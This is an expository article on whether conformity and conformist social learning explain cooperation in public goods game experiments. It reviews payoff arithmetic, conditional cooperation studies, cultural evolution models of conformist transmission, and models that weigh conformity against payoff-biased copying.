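# Conformity and convergence to group behaviour as explanations for cooperation in public goods games

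## The public goods game and what conformity could mean in it

A public goods game is an experiment in which each member of a small group receives some money and decides how much of it to contribute to a common project. The experimenter multiplies the contributions and shares the result equally among all members, including those who contributed nothing. Economists, psychologists and biologists use the game as a simple model of tax compliance, charitable giving, teamwork and the care of common resources. In all of these, the group does best if everybody contributes, but each member does best by letting the others contribute.

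People contribute more in public goods games than self-interest predicts, and their contributions tend to rise and fall with those of others in their group. One family of explanations holds that players conform, either by copying what is common in their group or by drifting toward its typical contribution. Rival explanations hold that players reciprocate (return benefit for benefit), imitate whoever earns most, or misunderstand the rules. Conformity might explain how much people contribute, or only why members of the same group end up contributing similar amounts. Which of these it could explain depends partly on what "conformity" means, and researchers have used the word in several ways.

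### Payoffs

In the standard linear game there are n players, each with an endowment e. Player i contributes x_i and earns

e − x_i + m · (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n).

Here m is the marginal return, the amount each player gets back from one unit contributed by anyone. It lies between 1/n and 1. A player who contributes a unit therefore gets back less than one unit, while the group gets back n · m units, which is more than one.

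*Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) used groups of four, 20 tokens per player and a marginal return of 0.4, and many later experimenters have kept these numbers. If nobody contributes, everyone earns 20. If everyone contributes everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. But if three players contribute everything and the fourth keeps everything, the fourth earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 and the other three earn 24. A player who is alone in contributing everything does worst, earning 8 while the others earn 28.

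Each token contributed costs the contributor a net 0.6 and gives 0.4 to each of the other three players. Players who care only about their own earnings will therefore free ride, which means contributing little or nothing while sharing in what others contribute. Because the loss per token is the same however much the others contribute, the payoffs of a single round give a player who understands them no selfish reason to follow the group. If contributions do follow the group, there must be another cause.

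### The usual results

First contributions typically average 40 to 60% of the endowment, and Carpenter (2004), in *When in Rome*, reports that the most common first-round choice is exactly half. Schäffer, Král and Kun (2025), in *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game*, found a similar pattern in a Hungarian online questionnaire that asked 265 people what they would contribute, with no real money at stake. The average answer was 54%, and about a third chose half. But the 44 Zurich students in the experiment by Fischbacher and colleagues, who played once for money, contributed an average of 6.7 tokens out of 20.

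When the game repeats, contributions tend to fall. Gächter (2007) describes this pattern over ten rounds in *Conditional Cooperation*, a survey of the field. Players who stay in the same group usually contribute more than players who are reshuffled every round, but their contributions tend to fall too. The decline is so regular that Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, could compare explanations of its speed using data from 237 published games. They favour the view that players start out uncertain or mistaken about the game and learn from their own earnings to contribute less.

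Contributions vary widely around these averages. Individuals contribute anything from nothing to their whole endowment, and groups that face identical payoffs can do well or badly depending on who is in them. In Gächter's account, people who are willing to contribute if others do can keep contributions high when they are grouped together, but they stop contributing when they meet free riders. Populations also differ. Weber, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *The behavioral mechanisms of voluntary cooperation across culturally diverse societies*, ran the same one-shot game with students in the United States, the United Kingdom, Morocco and Turkey, and found lower contributions in Morocco and Turkey. The students in all four countries responded to others' contributions in much the same way, and differed mainly in how much they expected others to contribute.

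### Conditional cooperation

Conditional cooperation is the tendency to contribute more when others contribute more. Several motives could produce this behaviour. A player may match the others because matching seems fair, because they deserve something in return, because standing out is unpleasant, because the others may know what they are doing, or because the player has misread the payoffs. Fischbacher and colleagues allowed that conditional cooperation might be a motive of its own or a consequence of other preferences. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (Baader, Gächter and colleagues, 2022) includes conformity to what seems socially appropriate among the candidate explanations. Evidence that people are conditional cooperators therefore does not by itself show that they conform.

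*Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments* (Chaudhuri, 2010) describes conditional cooperators as people whose contributions correlate with their beliefs about the group's average contribution. Gächter sees three problems with using that correlation to measure conditional cooperation. Beliefs form during the experiment, outside the experimenter's control. A free rider who expects others to contribute nothing looks the same as a conditional cooperator who expects the same. And people may project their own inclinations onto others, in which case the contribution shapes the belief rather than the other way round.

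Fischbacher and colleagues avoided this problem with a version of the strategy method, in which players state in advance what they would do in every possible situation. Each player chose an ordinary contribution and also filled in a table with 21 rows, one for each whole-number average contribution of the other three members from 0 to 20, writing what they would contribute in each case. A die then selected one member of each group to contribute according to the table, while the other three made their ordinary contributions. For example, if those three contributed 4, 6 and 8, the fourth player contributed the amount written in the row for their average, 6. Any row could determine a player's contribution, so players had a reason to fill in every row carefully. They played only once, so they had no reason to build a reputation, and a player interested only in money would have written 21 zeros.

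Thirteen of the 44 students were free riders, who entered zero whatever the others contributed. Half, 22, were conditional cooperators, whose entries rose with the others' average. Six had "hump-shaped" tables, in which entries rose with the others' average up to about 10 tokens and then fell, and three fitted no category. Only four of the conditional cooperators matched the others exactly. Most of the rest contributed somewhat less than the others' average, and only 11.9% of the entries in this category were above it. Fischbacher and colleagues called this a self-serving bias and suggested that it helps to explain why contributions decline in repeated games, since people who follow the group but give slightly less will lower the average, and free riders will lower it more.

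The result has held up in samples much larger than the original 44 students. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional Cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and tightened the definitions of the types. Conditional cooperation was again the predominant pattern, free riding was frequent, and very few people contributed a substantial amount regardless of what others gave. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (Burton-Chellew and colleagues, 2022) reports that the mean share of conditional cooperators in that review was 62%. Nearly all of the pooled studies come from a few rich Western countries, though Weber and colleagues point to similar results from Ethiopia, Vietnam and Colombia. Group size also seems to matter little. Li and Noussair (2023), in *Conditional cooperation and group size*, had the same people fill in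 tables for groups of different sizes and found a consistent share of conditional cooperators.

The 62% should be treated with caution. The usual criterion is a strong positive correlation with the others' average, so somebody who always contributes half as much as the others counts as a conditional cooperator. By the 2001 criteria, 80.4% of the Hungarian respondents qualified, but Schäffer and colleagues found that only 42.6% matched the others exactly. They preferred to call those who never exceeded the others, and sometimes fell short, "conditional free riders". Burton-Chellew and colleagues found far fewer exact matchers, 10%, among 845 participants who played for money. Schäffer and colleagues' argument that real stakes make little difference in this game therefore seems doubtful for exact matching.

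The types are not fixed kinds of people, either. Baader and colleagues gave participants eight two-player dilemmas with different payoffs, where one player moved after seeing the other's choice. More than 70% changed their strategy as second mover at least once. It is also unsafe to infer a motive from the conditional pattern. In a study by Burton-Chellew and colleagues, 76% of participants showed the pattern toward human partners, and 69% showed it even toward computers, which cannot benefit from a contribution.

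### Kinds of conformity

Carpenter uses "conformity" to mean copying the most prevalent behaviour in a population. Conformist transmission, a stricter notion from models of cultural evolution, means that people adopt the most common behaviour with a probability higher than its share of the population. If 60% of a group contributes, a conformist newcomer contributes with a probability above 0.6, while a newcomer who copies one person at random contributes with a probability of exactly 0.6. Copying at random is called unbiased copying because, although the newcomer still follows the group, the majority has no influence beyond its share.

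Because contributions are amounts of money, a player can also follow the group by averaging, that is, by moving part or all of the way toward the mean of the others' contributions. This can lead the player to an amount that nobody in the group has chosen.

Neither copying nor averaging says anything about what players want. A taste for conformity does: it is a preference under which differing from the group is itself a cost, whatever the money payoff. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Variance, norms and cooperative behavior in public goods games*, write down a closely related preference. In their model a player who contributes x, less than some norm c, suffers a psychological cost of γ(x − c)², where γ measures how much the player minds. Taking c to be the group's typical contribution turns this into a taste for conformity. The player raises x until one more token costs as much in money,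 1 − m, as it saves in discomfort, 2γ(c − x). This gives

x = c − (1 − m)/(2γ),

or zero if that number is negative. With a marginal return of 0.4 and γ = 0.1, the player stops 3 tokens short of the group. A taste for conformity can therefore produce the same slight undercutting that Fischbacher and colleagues observed, though so can other motives.

Carpenter borrows a distinction from the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard (1955), who held that people conform either to avoid sanctions for breaking a norm (normative influence) or to make use of what others have learned (informational influence). Either reason could explain any of the rules above. Carpenter thinks the popularity of contributing exactly half in the first round is consistent with players who are unsure what to do and try the middle to see what happens. Informational influence should be strong among such players.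 Normative influence should be weaker when players are anonymous and cannot punish one another, unless they bring a fear of disapproval from ordinary life.

Two cases show how far these ideas diverge. Both involve a group of five with a marginal return of 0.4. In the first, the other four members have just contributed 0, 0, 0 and 20, and in the second, 20, 20, 20 and 0. The table also includes payoff-biased copying, or copying those who earn more.

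| Rule | Others gave 0, 0, 0, 20 | Others gave 20, 20, 20, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Conformist copying (strongest form) | 0 | 20 |
| Unbiased copying | 0 three times in four, otherwise 20 | 20 three times in four, otherwise 0 |
| Full averaging | 5 | 15 |
| Taste for conformity (c = the others' mean, γ = 0.1) | 2 | 12 |
| Payoff-biased copying | 0 | 0 |

Under weaker forms of conformist copying, the player would give 0 in the first case more than three-quarters of the time, but not always. The entries for a taste for conformity depend on what the player treats as the group's behaviour. A player who dislikes differing from the most common contribution, rather than from the mean, would give 0 in the first case.

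In the first case, a player who contributes 0 could be copying either the majority or the best earner, and only the reverse case distinguishes the two. Unbiased copying and full averaging are also easy to confuse. In the first case, both lead to an average contribution of 5, so the mean over many players would not distinguish them. The spread would, because averagers contribute 5 while unbiased copiers keep contributing 0 or 20.

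The standard strategy method cannot make these distinctions because its table lists only averages, so a row for "5" covers both 0, 0, 0, 20 and 5, 5, 5, 5. Wang and colleagues therefore showed 120 participants the separate contributions of three groupmates, which always had a mean of 10. Participants contributed 5.23 tokens when they saw 10, 10, 10; 4.21 when they saw 5, 8, 17; and 3.35 when they saw 0, 11, 19. If people responded only to the mean, these three figures would have been about equal. However, the lowest contribution fell from 10 to 5 to 0 as the spread grew, so participants may have been reacting to the least generous member rather than to disagreement as such.

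Field evidence is usually consistent with even more explanations. Gächter describes an experiment by the economists Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier, who told some students at the University of Zurich that 64% of students had donated to two university funds in the past, and told others that 46% had. Those who heard the higher figure were more likely to donate. Reciprocity and unbiased copying would both have this effect. So would conformist copying, because 64% is a majority and 46% is not.

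### Level and similarity

Conformity could be meant to explain either the level of contributions, which is how much a group contributes on average, or their similarity, which is how close members' contributions are to one another. One can change without the other. Suppose four players each contribute 10 tokens in the first round, and in every later round each contributes nine tenths of what the others averaged in the round before. Their contributions are identical in every round but fall below 4 tokens by the tenth.

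The rules for following a group differ in how they affect its average contribution. If all members move the same fraction of the way toward the mean of the others, their contributions converge but the group's mean does not change. Unbiased copying also leaves the mean unchanged, apart from chance. Conformist copying shifts it toward whichever behaviour is already in the majority, which may be free riding as easily as full contribution. Carpenter's experiment illustrates the difference between convergence and cooperation. Players who saw each groupmate's contribution varied less than players who saw only the group's total, but their free riding grew faster.

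If players follow those around them, contributions should be similar within groups, and differences between groups should last. The level of contributions is harder to explain by conformity alone. Copying groupmates cannot explain why first-round contributions are about half the endowment, because nobody has yet seen a groupmate contribute. If conformity explains that starting point, it must be through habits that players picked up before they entered the laboratory.

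## Conformist transmission and why it might evolve

Players bring habits to the laboratory, many of them learned from other people. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson proposed that people learn with a bias toward whatever is common around them, and used this bias to help explain how large groups come to cooperate. The theory applies to any behaviour people learn from one another, from making tools to contributing to a common project.

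### The rule

Suppose a behaviour has two variants, A and B, and a share p of the population has A. In Boyd and Richerson's simplest model, each newcomer observes three randomly chosen people. If all three have the same variant, the newcomer adopts it. If they split two to one, the newcomer adopts the majority's variant with probability 2/3 + D/3 and the other with probability 1/3 − D/3, where D measures the strength of conformity. At D = 0, the newcomer in effect copies one of the three at random, which is unbiased copying. At D = 1, the newcomer always follows the majority. Negative values of D describe anticonformity, in which newcomers adopt the more common variant less often than its share.

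The chance that all three people have A is p³. The chance that exactly two have it is 3p²(1 − p), and the chance that only one does is 3p(1 − p)². Weighting each case by the probability of adopting A gives A's share among the newcomers:

p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)(2/3 + D/3) + 3p(1 − p)²(1/3 − D/3),

which simplifies to

p′ = p + D·p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

Conformity therefore changes A's share by D·p(1 − p)(2p − 1). The table shows the calculation when 70% of the population has A.

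| People with A among the three | Chance of seeing this | Adopts A if D = 0 | Adopts A if D = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.343 | always | always |
| 2 | 0.441 | two times in three | always |
| 1 | 0.189 | one time in three | never |
| 0 | 0.027 | never | never |
| **A's share among newcomers** | | **0.700** | **0.784** |

Unbiased copying leaves A at 70%, while following the majority of three raises it to 78.4%. If the next three generations also follow the majority, A rises to 88%, then 96%, then more than 99%.

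On a graph of the probability of adopting A against A's current share, unbiased copying is a straight diagonal line. Conformist copying is an S-shaped curve that lies below the diagonal when A is in the minority and above it when A is in the majority. If people look at only three others, the two differ by less than ten percentage points even at D = 1, so an experimenter needs a lot of data to tell them apart.

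The curve crosses the diagonal at a tipping point of one half. A population split evenly between the two variants stays that way, but any majority, however small, grows until everyone has the same variant. Denton, Liberman and Feldman (2021), in *On randomly changing conformity bias in cultural transmission*, let the strength of conformity, D, vary at random from one generation to the next. They proved that, with three role models, a variant that starts below one half still never rises above it.

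Swapping the labels A and B leaves the curve unchanged, so the rule favours a variant only because it is common. It can therefore spread free riding as readily as contribution.

With more than two variants, a variant can win without a majority. *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* (Denton, Liberman and Feldman, 2022) extends the three-person rule to any number of variants. A variant with share p changes by D·p(p − S), where S is the sum of the squares of all the shares. If three variants have 40%, 35% and 25%, S is 0.345. At D = 1, the leading variant rises to 42.2%, the second gains a fraction of a point before it starts to fall, and the third drops to 22.6%. Eventually only the first remains. This case is closer to a public goods game with 20 tokens, in which players choose among 21 possible contributions and the most common one may be chosen by far less than half of the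 group.

### Why natural selection might favour it

Common behaviours are often the ones that work, provided that people also learn for themselves. Suppose that trial and error has left 70% of a population with the better of two behaviours. A newcomer who copies one person at random gets the better behaviour 70% of the time, while one who copies the majority of three random people gets it 78.4% of the time, with little extra effort. This is the same arithmetic as in the table, and it also underlies Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which holds that a majority is more reliable than a single juror if each juror is right more often than not.

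Boyd and Richerson originally applied this argument to environments that differ from place to place. Migrants keep bringing in behaviours that suit other places, but these remain in the minority, so conformists tend to avoid them. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby objected that conformity would be harmful in environments that change over time. Just after a change, the behaviour that now works best is rare. If only 30% of people have it, someone who copies the majority of three random people acquires it 21.6% of the time, compared with 30% for someone who copies one person at random.

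Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, tested the objection with a simulation. The simulated population was divided into groups, usually two. Each group's environment was in one of two states, which favoured different behaviours, and it could switch between generations. Individuals genetically inherited two traits, L and D. L was how much they relied on copying rather than on their own learning, and D was how strongly they conformed when they copied.

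In each generation, individuals first copied a behaviour from the previous generation by the three-person rule. They then received a noisy cue about the state of their environment, which they followed if it was clear enough. Otherwise they kept the copied behaviour. Some then migrated to another group, after which selection gave individuals with the right behaviour for their environment a 1% advantage. At the start, 99.99% of the population relied entirely on individual learning, and the rest covered every other combination of 20 levels of L and 20 levels of D. Henrich and Boyd ran 152 such simulations for up to 300,000 generations each, varying the stability of the environment, the accuracy of the cues, the rate of migration and the number of groups.

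Strong conformity evolved under most conditions. In one series, with 2% migration and cues that were right 84% of the time, the strength of conformity, D, settled just below 1 as long as the environment had at least an 80% chance of staying the same from one generation to the next. It stayed above 0.8 until that chance fell to about 60%. The amount of copying, L, was much more sensitive to change, falling from 0.67 when the environment stayed the same 98% of the time to 0.20 when it did so 70% of the time. Tooby was therefore right that change makes the majority a worse guide, but selection mainly reduced how often individuals copied, and those who did copy still conformed.

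Conformity weakened when the cues were nearly useless, because the majority was then hardly more reliable than a random person. It also weakened when there was no migration, because nearly everyone already behaved correctly and conformity had few errors to filter out. Raising migration from 1% to 45%, however, left D almost unchanged. Henrich and Boyd found that, with any migration, heavy reliance on copying never evolved without conformity. They concluded that people probably conform, since people copy so much. That inference depends on which alternatives the simulation included. Conformity competed only with individual learning and unbiased copying, and nobody could see how well anyone else was doing.

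### Differences between groups

Conformity can also keep neighbouring groups different while people move between them. Suppose that 90% of one group and 10% of another follow some custom, and that in each generation 5% of the learners in each group learn from the other group. With unbiased copying, the gap between the groups shrinks by a tenth every generation and falls from 80 percentage points to fewer than 10 within 20 generations. (Henrich and Boyd, who use a similar example about bride price, say the gap shrinks by 5% per generation, but both groups change, so it shrinks twice as fast.) With D = 1, conformity offsets this mixing, and the custom settles at about 94% in one group and 6% in the other.

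This works only if conformity is strong enough relative to the amount of contact between groups. In the same example, the difference disappears if D is below one third. Even at D = 1, it disappears if more than one learner in eight learns from the other group.

The 1998 simulations recorded how L and D evolved but not how different the groups remained, so the case for lasting differences depends on reasoning like this and on ethnography. Henrich and Boyd point to the Nuer and the Dinka, two cattle-herding peoples of southern Sudan with the same technology and similar land. The Nuer began conquering Dinka territory after 1820. A century later, many conquered Dinka had adopted Nuer practices, but no Nuer had become Dinka. This is good evidence that the environment did not determine the customs, but weaker evidence for conformity. Henrich and Boyd accept that the differences could also last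 because people punish those who break with custom, or because anyone who abandons a custom alone is worse off.

Denton, Ram and colleagues (2020), in *Cultural evolution of conformity and anticonformity*, returned to Boyd and Richerson's mathematics and found that conformity does not always preserve differences between groups connected by migration. They concluded that its effect on the evolution of cooperation may be more complicated than earlier work had suggested. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* (2024) is more sceptical, citing recent theory in which cognitive biases greatly reduce conformity's power to maintain arbitrary traditions. Such biases can do this because they lower the tipping point. If people find one custom slightly more appealing or easier to remember, it can take over from a starting share below one half, and if the attraction is strong enough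 it can spread from almost nothing.

### Objections and later models

Conformist copying suppresses good behaviours while they are rare, even though it protects them once they are common. If 5% of a population uses a better method, a newcomer who copies the majority of three randomly chosen people will adopt it less than 1% of the time. Eriksson, Enquist and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical points in current theory of conformist social learning*, argued that earlier models had missed the importance of this effect. In their own models, random copiers outcompete conformists unless culture changes very slowly, when the two usually coexist. They also found that the ability to judge variants on their merits mattered more than any rule based on frequency, and they saw no strong evidence or theoretical reason for a general conformist bias. Denton (2023), in *Evolutionary dynamics of conformity*, also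 found that conformity can hinder the gradual improvement of tools and techniques.

Henrich and Boyd's simulated learners could conform or copy at random, but real people can often see who is doing well. In *Beyond existence and aiming outside the laboratory*, McElreath, Bell and colleagues (2008) therefore let five strategies compete for 5,000 generations: individual learning, unbiased copying, following the majority of three people, choosing the option with the best average payoff among three people, and a mixture that compared payoffs first and followed the majority if they were tied. Pure conformity won only when the environment was almost perfectly stable, and individual learning won when it was extremely unstable. Otherwise one of the two payoff-based strategies won, with the mixture doing better in the more stable environments.

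This is a serious problem for the view that people conform whatever the circumstances. However, the simulated learners knew exactly which behaviour had produced each payoff. McElreath and colleagues point out that real cues are harder to interpret, since a neighbour's good health could be due to diet, religion or close family ties. Conformity is more plausible when the results of a behaviour are delayed or difficult to trace.

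Conformity is also more useful when there are more options. When learners choose among many behaviours, their mistakes are spread across the wrong ones, so even a modest plurality is a good sign that an option works. If the best of four options has 40% of the population and each of the others has 20%, copying the most common choice is still correct, although 60% of people have chosen wrongly. Nakahashi, Wakano and Henrich (2012) found that conformity evolves more readily with more than two options, so the standard two-option model may understate how readily it evolves.

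People may also respond differently to majorities of different sizes. Someone might join a trend that 60% of their acquaintances follow but avoid one that 95% follow. The three-person rule cannot represent this because three people can only disagree two against one. When Denton and colleagues allowed more role models and a mixture of conformity and anticonformity, they found new equilibria where both variants persist. Under strong anticonformity, the variants' shares can also cycle or fluctuate chaotically. A majority may therefore stop growing before it includes everyone if people dislike being too typical.

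Finally, following the majority helps only if its members face the same problem as the learner. Efferson, Lalive and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity*, modelled learners who receive an imperfect signal of whether the people they observe have the same best option as they do. If mismatches are common enough and the signal is reliable enough, learners evolve to follow the majority among people like themselves and the minority among people unlike themselves. The tendency to follow the minority is usually weaker, because most learners in the model have the same best option as those they observe. In a 2025 model, *The evolution of similarity-biased social learning*, conformity evolves in most of the conditions modelled, but in diverse populations it benefits only learners who also prefer to learn from their own group.

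### What would show that people copy this way

Learners can follow the majority without a conformist bias. When 70% of a group chooses A, unbiased copying leads about 70% of learners to choose A, so only a share above 70% is evidence of conformist transmission.

Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, probably the best-known demonstration of conformity, cannot distinguish conformist from unbiased copying. Participants judged which of three lines matched a reference line, after actors had unanimously given the same wrong answer. Dubois (2026), in *The illusion of conformity*, notes that errors rose from under 1% among people answering alone to more than a third. This shows that groups influence people even against the evidence of their own eyes, but when a majority is unanimous, an unbiased copier and a conformist would both follow it every time. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to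 show people majorities of different sizes and check whether the response is S-shaped.

An S-shaped curve is not always conclusive evidence of conformist transmission either. The number of people who have adopted an innovation often follows an S-shaped curve over time, but this curve differs from the one that describes the copying rule. Henrich (2001), in *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations*, found that models of biased copying in general produce S-shaped adoption curves, particularly models with a conformist component. Copying successful people also produces them, because the behaviour spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few people remain to adopt it.

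Researchers dispute whether even an S-shaped curve shows conformity when it is inferred from population-level data. Alberto Acerbi and colleagues showed in 2016 that simulated people who preferred one variant, or who copied only certain individuals, could generate an S-shaped relationship between a variant's share and its adoption. Paul Smaldino and colleagues reran the simulations in 2017 with different assumptions. According to a 2022 review of the dispute by Denton and colleagues, the S-shape then disappeared for simple preferences and became slight for selective copying. In *Bugs and features. A reply to Smaldino et al. (2017)* (2017), Acerbi's group accepted that this critique was formally correct but argued that it mostly confirmed the importance of their findings. An S-shaped curve therefore makes conformity more likely, but observing what each person saw and then chose provides better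 evidence.

Groups can also become uniform without any copying. Dubois simulated foraging animals that learned by trial and error how much to explore, keeping whatever gave them the most energy. Across 972 combinations of conditions, the members converged on the same behaviour in about 95% of groups. On average, 28% of groups converged on their own initial average, as if the animals had been conforming. This was partly coincidence, because the most profitable level of exploration was sometimes close to where the group began, and partly because predators in the model attacked unusual individuals more often, which made it advantageous to be average. Players in a public goods game also face the same payoffs as one another, so they may end up behaving alike because they learn the same thing from those payoffs.

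### Measurements in the laboratory

The cleanest tests use tasks in which one person's choice does not affect another's earnings, so nobody has a reason to reciprocate. In a computer experiment by McElreath and colleagues, 163 students at the University of California, Davis, chose between planting wheat and potatoes. They played in anonymous groups of four to seven, on four "farms" of 15 "seasons" each. On each farm, one crop yielded 13 units on average and the other 10, with random variation, and students did not know which crop yielded more. After the first season on a farm, they could look up what each member of their group had planted and how much it had yielded.

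McElreath and colleagues then compared how well five learning rules predicted the students' 7,900 choices. The best by a wide margin was a rule that compared the average yields of the two crops and relied on their popularity when the yields were similar. For that second step, they estimated an exponent f in the formula

probability of copying A = a^f / (a^f + b^f),

where a and b are the numbers of people seen planting each crop. An exponent of 1 is unbiased copying, and anything above 1 is conformist. The estimate was 1.95. If three neighbours planted wheat and one planted potatoes, a student relying on popularity would thus copy wheat with a probability of 0.89 rather than 0.75.

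This is disproportionate copying, but it had a limited effect on the students' choices. Social information of any kind had a weight of about one third, and the students' own experience had the rest. Popularity mattered mainly when yields did not clearly favour one option. A rule that left out other people's yields gave a higher exponent of 3.4, but it put less weight on social information and predicted choices much less well. Estimates of conformity therefore depend on whether the experimenter accounts for payoffs. McElreath and colleagues fitted each rule to all the students together, so the study does not show what share of them were conformists.

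Efferson and colleagues separated the people who produced social information from those who used it. When everyone in a group observes everyone else repeatedly, it is hard to tell who influenced whom, which is also a problem in repeated public goods games. At the University of Lausanne, 70 "demonstrators" chose between two urns over blocks of five trials and learned from the balls they drew. Another 76 participants saw only how many of five demonstrators had chosen each urn in the last trial, and then made one choice of their own. The same colour of ball earned money for both roles in some blocks, and opposite colours did in others.

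In 90.7% of blocks, most demonstrators in a group found their best urn. When the winning colours matched, the learners followed the majority almost without exception, switching sharply as the number of demonstrators choosing an urn rose from two to three out of five. When the colours were opposite, they followed the minority just as strongly. Following the majority this closely is as conformist as a response can be, but it is also what anyone trying to earn money should do when the majority is nearly always right. Following the minority when the colours were opposite suggests that the participants were reasoning about the information rather than simply being drawn to majorities.

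A second experiment removed the incentives and information that might conflict with a basic preference for the majority. Only a few learners tended to follow the majority, and most did not respond systematically to others' choices. When learners did not know whether they shared an optimum with the demonstrators, they ignored them, even though they had no other information. This is the laboratory result most damaging to a theory in which conformity is a general habit that people carry from one situation to the next.

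Other tasks have produced more conformity. In an experiment by Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2016), which Denton and colleagues describe in their 2022 paper, people judged which of two to six lines was the longest. Conformity grew stronger as the number of lines increased, as the argument about scattered mistakes predicts. With two lines, it also grew with group size. The 2022 paper also cites studies in which adults conformed when judging whether two rotated shapes were identical, and in which older children conformed when judging which of two arrays had more dots, while young children did the opposite. People sometimes copy disproportionately, but how much depends on the task, their age and what else they know.

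Nearly all of these experiments offered a few unordered options, whereas contributions are amounts that can be close together or far apart. Heinrich Mora, Denton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity to continuous and discrete ordinal traits*, point out that researchers have studied conformity much less for ordered behaviours, such as the level of cooperation. Earlier models of such behaviours usually defined conformity as a preference for the average. Denton, Feldman and Johannemann (2026), in *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions*, instead defined it as a preference for values where many people cluster, and found that this fitted data on human decisions better than averaging did under many conditions. If a group's contributions cluster around 2 and 18 tokens, such a conformist would move toward one of the clusters rather than toward 10.

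## Copying the majority against copying the successful

Conformist copying can keep a behaviour common, but people also copy those who do well, and in a public goods game free riders do better than contributors. *Why People Punish Defectors* (Henrich and Boyd, 2001) combines both tendencies in one equation, which shows how strong conformity must be to sustain cooperation when nobody punishes free riders.

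### Two kinds of copying in one equation

In the model, each person either cooperates by contributing to a common project or defects by contributing nothing. When a share p of the population cooperates, one round of copying changes that share by

p(1 − p)[(1 − a)·b·(π_C − π_D) + a(2p − 1)].

Here π_C and π_D are the average earnings of cooperators and defectors. The weight of conformity, a, runs from 0, where only earnings influence copying, to 1, where only popularity does. The constant b scales earnings so that the largest possible difference is 1. Without it, the result would depend on whether earnings were in cents or dollars.

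The first term in the bracket lowers cooperation whenever defectors earn more. The second term makes the majority behaviour more common, and is Boyd and Richerson's conformist rule with a in place of D.

In a public goods game, free riders always earn more than contributors in the same group. Both receive the same amount from the project, so a free rider finishes ahead of a contributor by the whole contribution. In the four-player game with 20 tokens each, a lone free rider finishes 20 tokens ahead of the three full contributors, although a contributor who switched to free riding would gain only 12, because the project would shrink. Payoff-biased copiers respond to the 20-token gap, so copying the successful undermines cooperation more than the 12-token net cost of contributing would suggest.

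### How strong conformity has to be

Suppose first that the gap between defectors and cooperators is the largest difference in earnings that can arise. The scaled payoff difference is then −1, and the bracket becomes

−(1 − a) + a(2p − 1) = 2ap − 1.

Cooperation spreads only if p is greater than 1/(2a). Since p cannot exceed 1, this is impossible unless a is greater than one half. If a is 0.6, for example, cooperation spreads only when more than 83% of players cooperate. It rises by 0.7 percentage points in the next round if it starts at 90%, and falls by 0.6 points if it starts at 80%.

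The threshold of one half depends on how one scales the payoffs. Let d be the disadvantage of cooperators on the scale from 0 to 1. Cooperation then spreads if a(2p − 1) is greater than (1 − a)d, which means that

p > 1/2 + d(1 − a)/(2a).

This can hold for some p below 1 only if a is greater than d/(1 + d). If the disadvantage d is 1, a must again be above 1/2, but if d is 0.2, any a above 1/6 is enough. The table shows the share of cooperators above which cooperation spreads.

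| Weight of conformity, a | d = 1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | never spreads | never spreads | 90% |
| 0.4 | never spreads | 88% | 65% |
| 0.6 | 83% | 67% | 57% |
| 0.8 | 63% | 56% | 53% |

Henrich and Boyd divide earnings by the largest difference in their model. Without punishment, that difference is the cost of cooperating, so the disadvantage is 1 by construction. Other scales are just as reasonable. Earnings in the four-player game range from 8 to 44 tokens, and if people judge a gap of 20 against that range, the disadvantage is 0.56 and the threshold for *a* falls to about 0.36. If they compare how well others are doing in life, one contribution may make almost no difference. The threshold of one half therefore depends on the scale, and conformity alone could preserve cooperation that costs little compared with the other things that make people seem successful.

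### Whether people could conform that much

Henrich and Boyd think a conformity weight, a, above one half is very unlikely, because useful new practices would then never spread. While a new behaviour is rare, conformity opposes it with a weight of a. Payoff-biased copying favours it with a weight of only 1 − a, even if it is as much better than the old behaviour as the scale allows. If a is above one half, the new behaviour therefore dies out however good it is.

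The same reasoning applies to weaker conformity and smaller improvements. A common behaviour can resist any rare rival whose advantage is less than a/(1 − a). If a is 1/6, cooperation can survive a disadvantage of up to 0.2, but so can any tool, crop or remedy that is up to 0.2 worse than a rare alternative. A population that conforms enough to protect cooperation will therefore also keep many other inferior habits, unless it conforms more about cooperation than about other things.

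Henrich and Boyd doubt that people can tell cooperative dilemmas from other problems. These dilemmas include irrigation, meat sharing, warfare, taxes and voting, and they find it hard to imagine a mental mechanism that could recognise them all. However, the learners studied by Efferson and colleagues followed or avoided the majority depending on whether its members faced the same problem as the learners, so people can adjust how much they conform. The argument about innovation is also incomplete, because the equation leaves out people who work things out for themselves. If enough of them discover the same improvement independently, it can pass the tipping point without anyone copying it while it is rare.

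When most people defect, both terms in the bracket are negative, so free riding is stable at every value of a below 1. Cooperation is stable only when a is above the threshold. Even then, the tipping point is always above one half, so a population in which exactly half the members cooperate ends up with no cooperators. Conformity can explain why a cooperative group stays cooperative, but not how most of its members came to cooperate.

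Conformity slows the decline, but mainly because people who conform give less weight to earnings. Suppose half of a population cooperates and the disadvantage is 1. If everyone copies by payoff, the share of cooperators falls to 0.4% after three rounds. If conformity has a weight of 0.6, the share falls to 14%. If random copying replaces conformity at the same weight, 22% still cooperate. Conformity leaves fewer cooperators than random copying because it works against them once they are in the minority.

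### Other games and the spread between groups

Molleman, Pen and Weissing (2013), in *Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour*, compared how conformity affects three types of game. They found that in a social dilemma, such as a public goods game, enough conformity makes cooperation a stable outcome in addition to free riding, as the equation predicts.

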